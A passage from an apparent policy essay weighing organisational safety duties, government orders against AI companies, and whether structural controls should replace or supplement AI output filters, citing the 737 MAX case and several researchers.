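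Aviation is the usual model for organisational safety, but it has had the same problem. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX airliner, it told regulators that the subsystem's successful use in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The airliner's version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. Dobbe uses the case to argue that a company needs a strong safety culture of its own, even in an industry known for one. The example also weakens the case for outside approval, because approval adds little if regulators accept the company's own argument.

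Governments can abuse their power over AI companies, or give people reason to suspect they have. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department did not publish its order against Fable 5, its reasons or its legal basis. The department often sends such private letters to chip exporters, but it had never issued one so broad. The Department of War had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some observers suspected the government was singling the company out.

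Just Security adds that the government may have no choice but to use private orders unless it is willing to consider broader safety rules. Such rules would answer part of the objection, because a published rule that applies to every company is harder to use against one of them. They can't remove the danger entirely, because someone still has to decide which companies to investigate first and how severely to punish them.

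It is hard to say whether organisational duties reduce harm from AI, because outcome data are scarce. The Challenger and 737 MAX cases are persuasive, but the researchers chose them because they ended in disaster. Other organisations may have had the same rushed schedules and divided responsibilities without an accident. A fair test would compare incident counts at companies with and without a given duty, but only a handful of companies make the leading models, they change their practices constantly, and serious incidents are rare. Filters are easier to evaluate because testers can measure their failures directly, although those measurements don't show how much harm the filters prevent.

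### Replacing filters or adding to them

The debate is about which safeguards a company should build first and rely on most. Hardly anyone wants companies to switch their filters off. Burt and colleagues call filters necessary, though far from sufficient, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that training models to refuse is not useless.

Some people treat structural controls as the foundation because a hazard that has been removed doesn't need to be detected. Kroll and colleagues would rather design dangerous conditions out of a system than add controls to manage them, and complain that AI research neglects this. Koch says that filtering alone usually can't make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools. On this view, the design removes the worst possibilities and a filter handles the rest. The company can then accept more of the filter's mistakes and could set a more lenient threshold, which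 would reduce false refusals for honest users.

Those who see filters and structural controls as equal layers point out that some harm is complete once a user has read the answer, and restricting an agent's permissions does not prevent it. Most organisational duties apply before a product is released or after something has gone wrong, whereas a filter works during the conversation. The layers also depend on one another, because account reviewers need filters to flag suspicious activity and a company needs incident reports to learn which attacks its filters miss. Relying on structural controls alone would also be risky, since accounts can be stolen and agents can be too restricted to finish any work. If the layers fail on different inputs, using both lets less through than using either alone.

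The damage from a bypass depends largely on whether anything else stands between the model's output and the harm. A bank that uses an agent to pay invoices can limit which accounts the agent pays and require a person to approve large sums, so a missed attack need not cost much. A phishing email written by a model still has to get past a scanner. But if a public chatbot tells a poisoner which substance to use and how much, the remaining barriers are the difficulty of obtaining it and the chance that someone notices, and the company that runs the chatbot controls neither.
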